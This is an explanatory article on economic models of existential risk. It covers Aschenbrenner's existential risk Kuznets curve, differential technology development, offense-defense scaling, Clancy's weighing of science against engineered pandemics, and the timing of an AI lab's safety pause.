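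| Path | Growth of C | Growth of H | Hazard after 100 years | X over the century | Chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 2% | 0.122% | 0.111 | 89.5% |
| Everything faster | 3% | 3% | 0.135% | 0.117 | 89.0% |
| Safety alone faster | 2% | 3% | 0.090% | 0.095 | 90.9% |
| Consumption alone slower | 1% | 2% | 0.082% | 0.091 | 91.3% |

Speeding up all technologies makes the century slightly more dangerous, but speeding up only safety technologies makes it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose later papers mostly study faster progress in all technologies, accept that which technologies advance can matter more than how fast technology advances overall. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

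The path with slower consumption growth is the safest. C/H falls by 1% a year both on this path and on the path with faster safety growth, so their risks differ only because of the scale effect, as slower consumption growth also leaves the economy smaller. Lowering consumption growth by one percentage point reduces the hazard's growth rate by 0.4 points, while raising safety growth by one point reduces it by 0.3. If ε were 0.3 and β were 0.4, faster safety growth would reduce it more.

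But slowing consumption growth requires a far larger sacrifice. After a century, total consumption would be about 2.7 times today's level at 1% growth, which is 63% less than the 7.4 times it would reach at 2%. To get the same reduction in X by speeding up safety, a society would need safety output to grow at 3.33% a year.

Some of that growth could come from better safety ideas. If the society instead had to get all the extra safety output by moving workers, and started with 5% of them in safety, it would need about 19% there by the end of the century. Consumption would then be about 15% lower than on the baseline, which is a large sacrifice but much smaller than 63%. The lower consumption would also reduce the hazard a little further.

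The people in Aschenbrenner's simulation would lose much more from a slowdown than they would gain. They have chosen to put about 95% of workers in consumption, which, under his condition for the best division of workers, implies that they would give up about 0.16% of their consumption for a 1% lower hazard rate. Cutting consumption by 1% and doing nothing else lowers the hazard rate by 0.4%, which is worth only about 0.07% of consumption to them. Somebody who cared more about the distant future would value the same reduction more, but could still get it with a smaller loss of consumption through safety work.

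A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* describes the alternative to a slowdown as flattening the hazard curve, by spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping consumption or its growth constant. The commenter thinks this is mostly what people concerned about existential risk already try to do. In the model, a society can't quite do this by moving workers, because each worker who joins the safety sector leaves the consumption sector. It can do it with better safety ideas, or by giving safety work part of the gains from growth.

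Over longer periods, speeding up only the risky technologies can turn possible survival into certain catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the product of a technology part that grows as (1 + t)^k and a safety part that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of technology. If k is 0.5, then X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If an acceleration raises k to 1.5 without changing the safety part, the hazard still falls every year, but X becomes infinite.

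### The leverage of a small safety sector

Aschenbrenner argues that there are probably very valuable opportunities to work on safety today because so few people do it. In his model, this follows from the way percentages work in a small sector. If 95% of workers make consumption goods and one worker in a hundred moves to safety, the consumption workforce falls from 95 to 94 and the safety workforce rises from 5 to 6. Consumption output falls by 1.1%, safety output rises by 20%, and the hazard rate becomes

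(94/95)^0.4 · (6/5)^(−0.3) = 0.943

times its old value, a fall of about 5.7%. The next table makes the same move at different starting points.

| Workers in safety, out of 100 | Change in C | Change in H | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | −1.0% | +100% | −19.1% |
| From 5 to 6 | −1.1% | +20% | −5.7% |
| From 10 to 11 | −1.1% | +10% | −3.3% |
| From 20 to 21 | −1.3% | +5% | −1.9% |
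| From 50 to 51 | −2.0% | +2% | −1.4% |

The gain shrinks quickly as the safety sector grows, while each move costs a larger percentage of consumption. For small moves, each 1% of consumption that society gives up in this way lowers the hazard by about

ε + β · (L_C/L_H) per cent

where L_C and L_H are the numbers of workers in consumption and safety. This is 6.1% when the division is 95 to 5, and 0.7% when it is even. It approaches 0.4%, the effect of giving up consumption and getting no safety output in return, as nearly everyone moves into safety.

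Even when leverage is high, not everyone would want to move more workers. The people in Aschenbrenner's simulation have already made the trade-off they prefer, so someone with their preferences would value a 5.7% lower hazard at about 0.9% of consumption, slightly less than the 1.1% it costs. The opportunity he describes is for people who put more weight on the long-run future than the public does.

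The size of the gain also depends heavily on what counts as safety output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. That is roughly one millionth of the world economy, which exceeds $80 trillion. If this were all the world's safety output, another $100 million a year could double it and, according to the formula, cut the hazard by 19%, which is hard to believe.

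They think the figure is probably far too low for their purposes. It leaves out the consumption people forgo because of regulation, and many efforts against smaller disasters also reduce existential risk. With a broader definition, the safety sector would be larger and an extra dollar spent on safety would do less. β may also not be constant when safety output is very small, in which case the formula exaggerates what the first safety workers achieve.

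Safety efforts have much less leverage in the later model, where the hazard is proportional to x^b. Here x is the fraction of possible consumption that policy allows, and b is 2 in the simulation. Lowering x from 0.95 to 0.94 reduces the hazard by 2.1%, about a third as much as in the 2019 model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is above 1 so that safety efforts have diminishing returns, an assumption they consider reasonable partly because of cost-effectiveness estimates by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. But even the initial returns are limited, since the first 1% of consumption given up for safety lowers the hazard by about 2%, whereas the first few safety workers in the 2019 formula have an almost unlimited effect.

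Moving scientists into safety lowers the hazard more slowly than moving workers, because scientists' ideas take time to accumulate. Suppose 5% of scientists work on safety and both stocks of ideas grow at 1.8% a year, the long-run rate in Aschenbrenner's simulation. Moving 1% of all scientists from consumption to safety raises the number of safety scientists by 20%, but with his λ of 0.3 they find only 5.6% more ideas per year. After fifty years the hazard is about 1.5% lower than it would have been, whereas moving the same percentage of workers lowers it by 5.7% immediately. The reduction from moving scientists eventually reaches about 10%, but it takes more than 250 years to exceed the reduction from moving workers. A society that expects to need much better safety technology therefore has to start the research long before the need is greatest.

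### When a safety advance is worth most

A safety advance is worth the area that it removes under the hazard curve. If a new technology permanently lowers the hazard by a fraction r from some date onwards, it saves

r · (cumulative risk still ahead at that date)

For example, suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, rises by 1% a year for fifty years to a peak of 0.165%, and then falls by 2% a year. With a β of 0.3, an advance that raised safety output by 42% would lower the hazard by 10%. The table shows how much it would save at different times, if nothing else changed.

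| When the advance arrives | Cumulative risk still ahead | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.147 | 0.0147 |
| At the peak, in year 50 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| In year 100 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |

The advance is worth nearly twice as much today as at the peak of the hazard, even though the hazard is lower today, because all of the risk is still to come. By the peak, almost half of the total risk has passed, and no later invention can reduce it.

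In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the remaining hump is much larger. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 19.3%, so X is about 1.65. Permanently cutting the hazard by 10% from today would raise that chance to about 22.8%, again if nothing else changed.

Aschenbrenner points out that this value depends on the hazard eventually falling fast enough. If X is infinite, a permanent 10% reduction leaves it infinite and only delays catastrophe. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the reduction would lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from 1,000 years to about 1,111.

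Most policies, though, only bring forward a technology that would have been invented anyway, so their benefit is limited to the risk removed during the years gained. In the same example, moving the advance from year 10 to today saves about 0.0011, while moving another advance of the same size from year 55 to year 45 saves about 0.0016. A head start of a fixed length is therefore worth most if it covers the peak. The research may still have to begin much earlier for the technology to be ready by then.

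A head start is also worth more when technology is moving quickly. If safety output grows 2% a year, getting five years ahead of schedule raises it by about 10% and lowers the hazard by 3%. If it grows 30% a year, the same five years raise it about 4.5-fold and lower the hazard by 36%. This may help explain why *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, says that several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is coming soon.

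Early safety research may be less productive than later research, and its results may not apply to the technologies that turn out to be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines this for an AI lab that can pause development to do safety research. Its scenario runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

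While the lab pauses, the AI it already has remains dangerous. The value of a month's pause, measured in cumulative risk saved, is therefore

m · A − w

where A is the cumulative risk still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of research lowers it, and w is the hazard of waiting for a month. At the start, with the lab's usual 5% of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development proceeds and becomes negative at about month 16. By then the current AI is so dangerous, and so little risk remains ahead, that a pause does more harm than good.

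The paper compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab also moves its capability research compute into safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, pausing at the start is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start is still the best time if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, the best date moves to about month 2, but waiting until then has almost no benefit.

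Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Pausing at about month 9 is then best, and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. Pausing at the start cuts it by 44.8 points, so the lab would lose little by pausing too early. These figures come from a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements of how productive safety research is.

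## How can real technologies be sorted when many do both?

In Aschenbrenner's model, each scientist adds either to consumption ideas or to safety ideas, but much real research adds to both. For example, a better method of designing proteins could help one laboratory make an industrial enzyme, another make a vaccine, and a third make a more dangerous pathogen. The q/p rule still applies to such a method, but developing it brings both the q and the p.

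The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 article that useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He thought that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, and that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten.

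A funder can also choose what people build on a discovery. Suppose a discovery raises consumption output and safety output by 1% each. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the discovery raises the hazard by 0.1%. If a programme turns the discovery into safety applications that add another 0.5% to safety output, the discovery and the programme together lower the hazard by 0.05%. If somebody was going to make the discovery anyway, the funder should judge the programme alone, which lowers the hazard by 0.15%.

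### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, divide technologies more finely than the model does. They argue that work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape technologies one at a time, and had paid too little attention to how one technology can reduce the risk from another. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, discusses the examples in this table in a chapter partly based on the paper and also titled *Differential Technology Development*. The last column translates the categories into the hazard formula.

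| Category | What it does | Example | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Making a pathogen more transmissible | Raises C |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to reduce its harm | Carbon capture at a power plant | Raises H |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens | Raises H |
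| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | Lowers ε, δ̄ or both |

The line between safety and defensive technologies is blurry. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although manufacturers build them into the car. The formula treats both categories alike, but in practice a safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous one, while a defensive technology such as a vaccine works without the cooperation of the person who releases the pathogen. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented them, took many years to implement them properly, and may even have set the codes to all zeros. In the model's terms, safety technology had improved but safety output had hardly changed.

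A safety technology can also raise consumption output. Carbon capture, for example, might lead a country to burn more fuel. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, a 10% rise in safety output no longer reduces risk overall once consumption output rises by about 7.4% in response.

Substitutes fit neither sector, because they change how much danger comes with a given amount of consumption. The 2019 formula treats this relationship as fixed, so it needs a slight extension. Suppose, for illustration, that fossil fuels cause a fifth of the hazard, and that this part has an elasticity of 0.8 with respect to consumption output. Everything else causes the other four fifths, with an elasticity of 0.3. The whole hazard then has an elasticity of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

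If a harmless energy source replaced all fossil fuels, the hazard would immediately fall by a fifth, and ε would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. With β = 0.3 and both outputs growing 2% a year, the hazard would then stay constant instead of rising by 0.2% a year.

Safety work can offset ε only up to a limit, which is 0.6 when β is 0.3 and the research scale effect is 1. If ε is above that limit, a substitute that lowered it to 0.5 would make survival possible, while extra safety work would not. But cheap substitutes also make people richer, and higher consumption increases the remaining dangers. In the fossil fuel example, consumption output would have to slightly more than double to cancel the initial fall in the hazard.

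Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, so a society that failed to foresee a danger can still look for a substitute. They find it "sometimes viable" to anticipate what technologies will do and to speed up or delay their arrival, both of which the approach requires. In their revised 2023 abstract, they describe it as one lens for generating policy options, which governments should then assess more broadly.

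### When more investment changes the sign

A technology that helps attackers and defenders equally can be harmful at one scale and beneficial at another. This can't happen in Aschenbrenner's formula, because doubling both outputs always multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how the results of attacks change when both sides invest more.

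One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system contains M flaws, and each side finds them at random and independently of the other. If the attacker finds k_A of them and the defender finds and fixes k_D, the expected number of zero days is

k_A · (M − k_D)/M

When both sides find the same number k, this becomes k · (1 − k/M). With ten flaws, it rises until each side finds five, then falls to zero when each finds all ten.

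The model also gives a version of the q/p rule if the danger is proportional to the number of zero days. A 1% increase in k_A then raises the danger by 1%, while a 1% increase in k_D lowers it by k_D/(M − k_D) per cent. The equivalent of ε is therefore always 1, but the equivalent of β grows as the defender finds more flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero days | q/p a new search tool needs to reduce danger |
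|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | More than 9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | More than 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | More than 1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | More than 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.9 | More than 0.11 |

An automated search tool that made both sides 1% more effective would have a q/p of 1. It would increase the danger in the first two rows and reduce it in the last two. Anyone who predicted the later effect of such tools from their early effect would therefore be wrong.

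Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a defensive line, and a larger attacking force can exploit them. With enough troops, the defender can hold the whole front. In general, the pattern appears if four conditions hold. The attacker can succeed through gaps at low investment, the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, full cover at a point stops an attack there, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

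Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If an attacker fires ten missiles, the defender fires ten interceptors, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred of each, twenty get through. The defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

The zero-day model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. A defender that adds flaws to its code faster than it can fix them may never reach the safe end of the table. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their paper doesn't establish whether biotechnology follows the same pattern. However, it shows that a constant β can be a poor assumption, and that a decision-maker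 needs to know how far defence has already progressed.

### An early estimate from survey answers

Bostrom had argued that developing superintelligence early might protect humanity from other technologies. In 2015 the GiveWell blog published *Differential technological development*, a post written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. It tried to estimate numerically whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the total risk of extinction by 2100.

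The inputs came from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. The calculation's assumptions were that the other 14 points were spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and that safe advanced AI would end these other risks. AI arriving a year sooner would therefore remove 14/85, or about 0.165, percentage points of other risk. Speeding up AI by a year would increase total risk only if it raised the risk from AI by more than that, which is 3.3% of the initial AI risk.

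The post gives only an example, not an estimate, of how much acceleration would raise the risk from AI. In the example, 20 more years of safety research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk, less than the 0.165 points that the acceleration would remove, so faster AI would make extinction slightly less likely.

This result reverses if the risk from AI is more than about 47% of all the other risks combined, assuming that 20 years of research always halves the AI risk. The survey's figure was 36%, so raising its AI estimate from 5 points to 7 and leaving the rest unchanged would be enough. In a comment under the post, Brian Tomasik put the risk from AI at nearly ten times the others. With that estimate, the model implies that AI should not be sped up.

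The assumption that the other risks are spread evenly over time also matters. If dangerous nanotechnology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, getting AI a year earlier does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would have come first anyway. The post lists this among its limitations. The survey's respondents were probably unusually worried about catastrophe, and the post expresses little confidence in their probabilities.

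*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison with different guesses. It assumes that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. Under these assumptions, delay reduces total risk unless the other risks exceed about 1% a year. The assumed benefit of a year of research is eight times that in the GiveWell example, and neither number was measured.

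### Weighing science against engineered pandemics

Clancy weighs the effects of science as a whole on income and health against the danger that it will help small groups engineer deadly viruses. He asks what would happen if science stopped for one year. In the future, people would be a little poorer and less healthy than otherwise, but the "time of perils", when such viruses become feasible, would begin a year later.

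His simplest calculation imagines a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils begins, and each extra year in it brings an additional probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the extra year costs 2d lifetimes. The benefits of science arrive slowly, and only the grandchild gets them. Higher income improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% and better health by 0.261%. Science is worth continuing if

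2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

or if d is below about 0.19% a year.

The full model adds up everyone's welfare over time. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become useful technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a dangerous virus would spread within months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer apply. This assumption gives less weight to distant benefits. With his preferred treatment of health, the break-even value of d is 0.13%.

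To estimate the actual value of d, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which experts debated superforecasters, people with a good record in short-term forecasting. Neither group forecast d directly, so he infers it from their answers about large pandemics and extinction. The next table gives the results from his preferred version.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per year, d | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
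| Good done by a dollar of science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Extra chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | 95 years |

If one ignores extinction, the benefits of science well exceed its harms under either group's forecasts, since even the experts' d is less than a third of the break-even value. The timing of the danger makes little difference. In a simpler version of the model with the experts' forecasts, moving the start of the danger from 15 years away to next year lowers the return on science from 239 to 227.

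Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything after the present era. The last row measures the value of that future in years of the world's present welfare. Someone should prefer the pause if they think the future is worth more than 95 such years under the experts' forecasts, or about 19,000 under the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate of extinction risk, which comes from only 14 people, is 143 times the superforecasters' estimate.

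Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks, and people who worried more about AI also gave higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which looks like general pessimism. He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. If they are, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late. Separately, he sees an even chance that faster science would reduce extinction risk by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

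Given the returns in the table, even a 6% chance makes a pause better if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. This ignores any lives that faster science saves from extinction in the other cases. Clancy acknowledges that large losses in a few cases could outweigh the gains in the rest, but he declines to do this calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on faster science.

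Clancy also calculates that a year of extra scientific progress would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2%, for as long as the danger lasts, to compensate for bringing the danger forward. He estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by 0.26%, so if it reduced extinction risk at the same rate, it would fall far short.

All of this concerns science on average. A funder choosing between vaccine research and virus engineering would need a separate estimate for each, which Clancy doesn't provide.

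### What a decision-maker would have to know

To apply the q/p rule, a decision-maker has to know how much a technology, including what other people build on it, will raise consumption output and safety output compared with what would have happened without the decision. They also need to know the ratio ε/β at the current scale of both sectors. Finally, they need some assurance that their decision will affect how soon the technology arrives, since a grant that only replaces someone else's grant would not.

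Small errors matter near the threshold. With Aschenbrenner's parameter values, overestimating a technology's effect on safety output by 0.3 percentage points can be enough to make a technology that raises risk appear to lower it. An error of the same size hardly matters for a technology that raises safety output by 20%.

Sandberg gives examples of how badly people can misjudge a technology. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would "make war impossible". In the 1960s, Soviet officials saw no significant military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

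A technology's danger is easier to predict when it follows from the technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than chemical explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Steady trends and slow diffusion also help, because people can extrapolate from early effects. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge, because most of their effects come through inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

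The clearest candidates for acceleration have one direct use. Sandberg's example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Large quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, so researchers know what the defence has to do and can develop it before the threat arrives.

Speeding up such defences can also be more reliable than holding back dangerous technologies, because a single funder can start a project. Suppose ten funders decide independently, and each has only a 30% chance of recognising a good safety project. The chance that at least one funds it is 97%. But if each has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Preventing the harmful project requires all ten to abstain, so in practice they have to share information or agree on rules.

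## How does risk change when a richer society chooses to spend more on safety?

People facing a rising hazard would probably not keep the same share of effort in safety. In the main part of his 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner therefore replaces the constant shares with a planner, an imagined decision-maker who divides people between consumption work and safety work to make a typical person's life go as well as possible. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, the planner moves more and more people into safety work. The hazard can then eventually fall, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. But the planner also cuts back on safety work when safety technology improves, which offsets part of the benefit of the better technology.

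### The planner's problem

The planner maximises expected discounted welfare:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · M(t) · u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

M(t) is the chance that civilisation survives until year t, u is the utility a person gets from consumption c, and ρ is the rate of impatience. If ρ is 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as welfare today. The planner also ignores how many people will be alive. Aschenbrenner notes that counting a growing population would have the same effect as lowering ρ.

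Each year, the planner decides how many people become scientists, and how to divide scientists and workers between the consumption and safety sectors. The division of workers depends on how the benefits of safety and consumption compare. Raising safety output by 1% lowers the hazard rate δ by β%. The benefit is proportional to βδv, where v is the expected discounted utility of the whole future, which a catastrophe would destroy. Raising consumption by 1% brings a benefit proportional to u′(c) · c, where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, but it also raises the hazard rate by ε%, causing a loss proportional to εδv.

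Dividing everything by u′(c) · c expresses the value of the future in years of current consumption:

ṽ = v/(u′(c) · c)

One more worker raises output by a larger percentage in a small sector than in a large one. At the best division, moving a worker in either direction brings no gain, so

βδṽ/L_H = (1 − εδṽ)/L_C

which rearranges to the planner's condition:

L_H/L_C = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ)

The product δṽ determines how many people work on safety. It rises if the world becomes more dangerous or if people value the future more highly. If εδṽ reached 1, the added danger from extra consumption would cancel out its benefit, so the planner always keeps δṽ below 1/ε.

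In Aschenbrenner's simulation, 95% of workers are in consumption today, which implies that δṽ is about 0.16. Since the hazard is 0.1%, ṽ is about 160, so people value the whole future as much as 160 years of their current consumption. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, about 10% of workers would be in safety if δṽ were 0.33, a third if it were 1, and three quarters if it were 2. The condition for allocating scientists has an extra factor for how the value of ideas changes over time, but it depends on δṽ in the same way.

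### Why wealth raises the value of survival

Aschenbrenner uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero. The curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), so an extra 1% of consumption is worth an amount proportional to c^(1−γ).

If γ is 1, a 1% increase in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. It is worth more to the rich person if γ is below 1, and less if γ is above 1. With a γ of 1.5, for example, quadrupling someone's consumption halves the value of a further 1% increase. But a year of life does not lose value as people get richer, so when γ is above 1 they become willing to give up a growing fraction of their consumption for safety.

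The value of a year of life, divided by the value of a year's consumption, is

ũ = u(c)/(u′(c) · c) = ū · c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

In the simulation, γ is 1.5 and ũ is 4 today, as it would be for a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. ũ rises to 10 if consumption quadruples and to 58 if it grows a hundredfold. If γ were 0.5, ũ would instead fall from 4 to 3 and 2.2 at those consumption levels, and it would never go below 2.

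Impatience affects the level of concern but does not stop it from growing. The value of the future is

ṽ = ũ/(ρ + δ − g_v)

where g_v is the growth rate of v. Doubling ρ from 2% to 4% roughly halves ṽ, but ũ still rises without limit if γ is above 1. Given the simulation's starting point, a planner with a ρ of 4% would care as much about survival as one with a ρ of 2% does today once consumption was about 2.8 times higher. At 1% growth, that takes about a century.

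Aschenbrenner compares the effects of wealth and patience. When people are fairly rich, doubling their consumption raises ṽ as much as lowering ρ from 2% to 1.41% if γ is 1.5, to 1% if γ is 2, or to 1.87% if γ is 1.1. The effect is larger when people are poorer. At today's ũ of 4, doubling consumption is roughly equivalent to lowering ρ to 1.2%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls this shift a "pivot to safety" and links it to people valuing each extra dollar of consumption less than the last while valuing every extra percentage point of survival probability equally.

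### When spending more is enough

Whether the planner's response makes survival possible depends on both γ and the scale effect:

| | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Safety share shrinks, hazard still falls, survival possible | Nearly everyone moves into safety, hazard falls, survival possible |
| ε above β, within the limit | Hazard does not fall fast enough, catastrophe certain | Nearly everyone moves into safety, hazard falls, survival possible |
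| ε beyond the limit | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The limit is still at ε equal to 1 + R times β. When ε is above β, a "high" γ is one above 1. When ε is below β, the threshold is a little higher, at 1 + (β − ε)(1 + 1/R). For example, it is 1.2 when ε = 0.3, β = 0.4 and R = 1.

In the top row, a planner can make society less safe than constant shares would. Suppose ε is 0.3, β is 0.4, R is 1, population grows 1% a year and γ is below 1. With constant shares, the hazard falls by 0.2% a year. Aschenbrenner's growth formulas imply that the planner moves people into consumption as safety improves, so the hazard falls by only 0.11% a year. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, X is 0.9 under the planner and 0.5 with constant shares, so the chance of survival is 41% instead of 61%.

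In the middle row, the outcome depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the planner shifts people into safety work fast enough to overcome the scale effect. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life stays limited relative to consumption, and the planner tolerates a hazard that never approaches zero. For example, with a γ of 0.75 and the simulation's other values, the hazard settles at about 2.9% a year.

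The formula printed in Aschenbrenner's paper would give 0.9% instead. Its expression for ṽ reverses the signs of δ and g_v, although the paper's own optimality condition gives the version used here. The error also changes the level at which the hazard settles, but not his conclusion, since any constant hazard above zero makes eventual catastrophe certain.

### The 2019 simulation

The long-run results do not show the path leading to them, so Aschenbrenner simulates one for the middle row with high γ. He sets ε to 0.4, β to 0.3, γ to 1.5 and ρ to 2%. He chooses the remaining values so that one year of the simulation resembles the present, with a hazard of about 0.1% and about 95% of workers in the consumption sector. Other economists had used 0.1% as a benchmark, following Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change. Aschenbrenner says this is not a formal calibration.

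The simulated path covers more than 1,500 years, with the present at year 600. At first people are poor, and the hazard is low because the economy is small. As the economy grows, the scale effect raises the hazard. People also begin to value survival more, and workers start moving into safety, but for a long time this only slows the rise. Scientists make the same move later. Eventually safety output grows fast enough relative to consumption output that the hazard starts to fall.

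Aschenbrenner's formulas imply that, in the long run, consumption per person grows by about 0.5% a year, although it could grow by 1.8% with constant shares. Safety output per person grows at the full 1.8%. The hazard falls by about 0.24% a year, so it takes about 280 years to halve. By then almost everybody works on safety, but consumption per person is still growing.

The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 19.3%, assuming a hazard of 0.1% today. If the whole hazard curve were half as high, the chance of survival would be 44%, and if it were twice as high, 3.7%.

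The planner therefore accepts a roughly four in five chance that civilisation eventually destroys itself. This is the best path for impatient people because most of the danger lies in centuries they give almost no weight. Aschenbrenner suggests that the apparent rise in existential risk over the past century may not be a failure of markets or governments, since risk would rise for a while even if ideal institutions served an impatient public. Actual institutions may well do worse than the planner.

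### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Aschenbrenner calls this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that income inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists later suggested an environmental Kuznets curve for pollution, and Nancy Stokey explained in a 1998 paper how it could arise. In her model, pollution first grows with the economy. If γ is above 1, people eventually prefer a cleaner environment to further consumption, and pollution falls.

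Aschenbrenner thinks that the similarity to Stokey's model of pollution supports his result, but reacting late has different consequences in the two cases. Pollution in Stokey's model makes people worse off while civilisation continues, so a society that reacts late can still become cleaner. A civilisation that destroys itself while existential risk is rising never reaches the later period when the risk is low.

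The curve is also hard to test. Aschenbrenner warns that someone looking at a few hundred years around the present would probably see only rising risk. Data from that period would look much the same whether risk was going to fall later or keep rising until civilisation ended.

### A later model with technology and policy

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, people consume C = T · x, where T is the technology level and x is the fraction of it that policy lets them consume. Society gives up the rest, either by paying for safety measures such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. One can write the hazard rate, δ̄ · T^a · x^b, as a ratio of consumption to technology:

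δ = δ̄ · C^b/T^(b−a)

Under the assumption that b is larger than a, better technology lowers the hazard at any given level of consumption. In the simulation, a is 1 and b is 2, so the hazard is proportional to C²/T, where C is consumption and T is technology. If technology grows 2% a year and people hold their consumption constant, the hazard falls 2% a year. If consumption instead grows 1% a year, the hazard stays constant.

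This ratio resembles C/H in the 2019 model, but T is the level of technology in general. A vaccine and a method of engineering pathogens are both part of T, so nobody can use the formula to decide which of them to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their results concern faster movement along a given sequence of inventions. A subsidy that sped up a risky technology but not the safety technologies that would otherwise have come with it might not lower X.

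The planner in this model has one choice, x. At first, the best choice may be to consume everything, with x equal to 1. Once it is worth giving up some consumption, the planner balances the value of 1% more consumption against the harm it does:

C^(1−γ) = b · δ · v

This rearranges to

δ = C^(1−γ)/(b · v)

which explains why survival is possible only if γ is above 1. In that case v cannot exceed a fixed maximum, because utility itself has a ceiling, while C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, and X is finite. If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep X finite.

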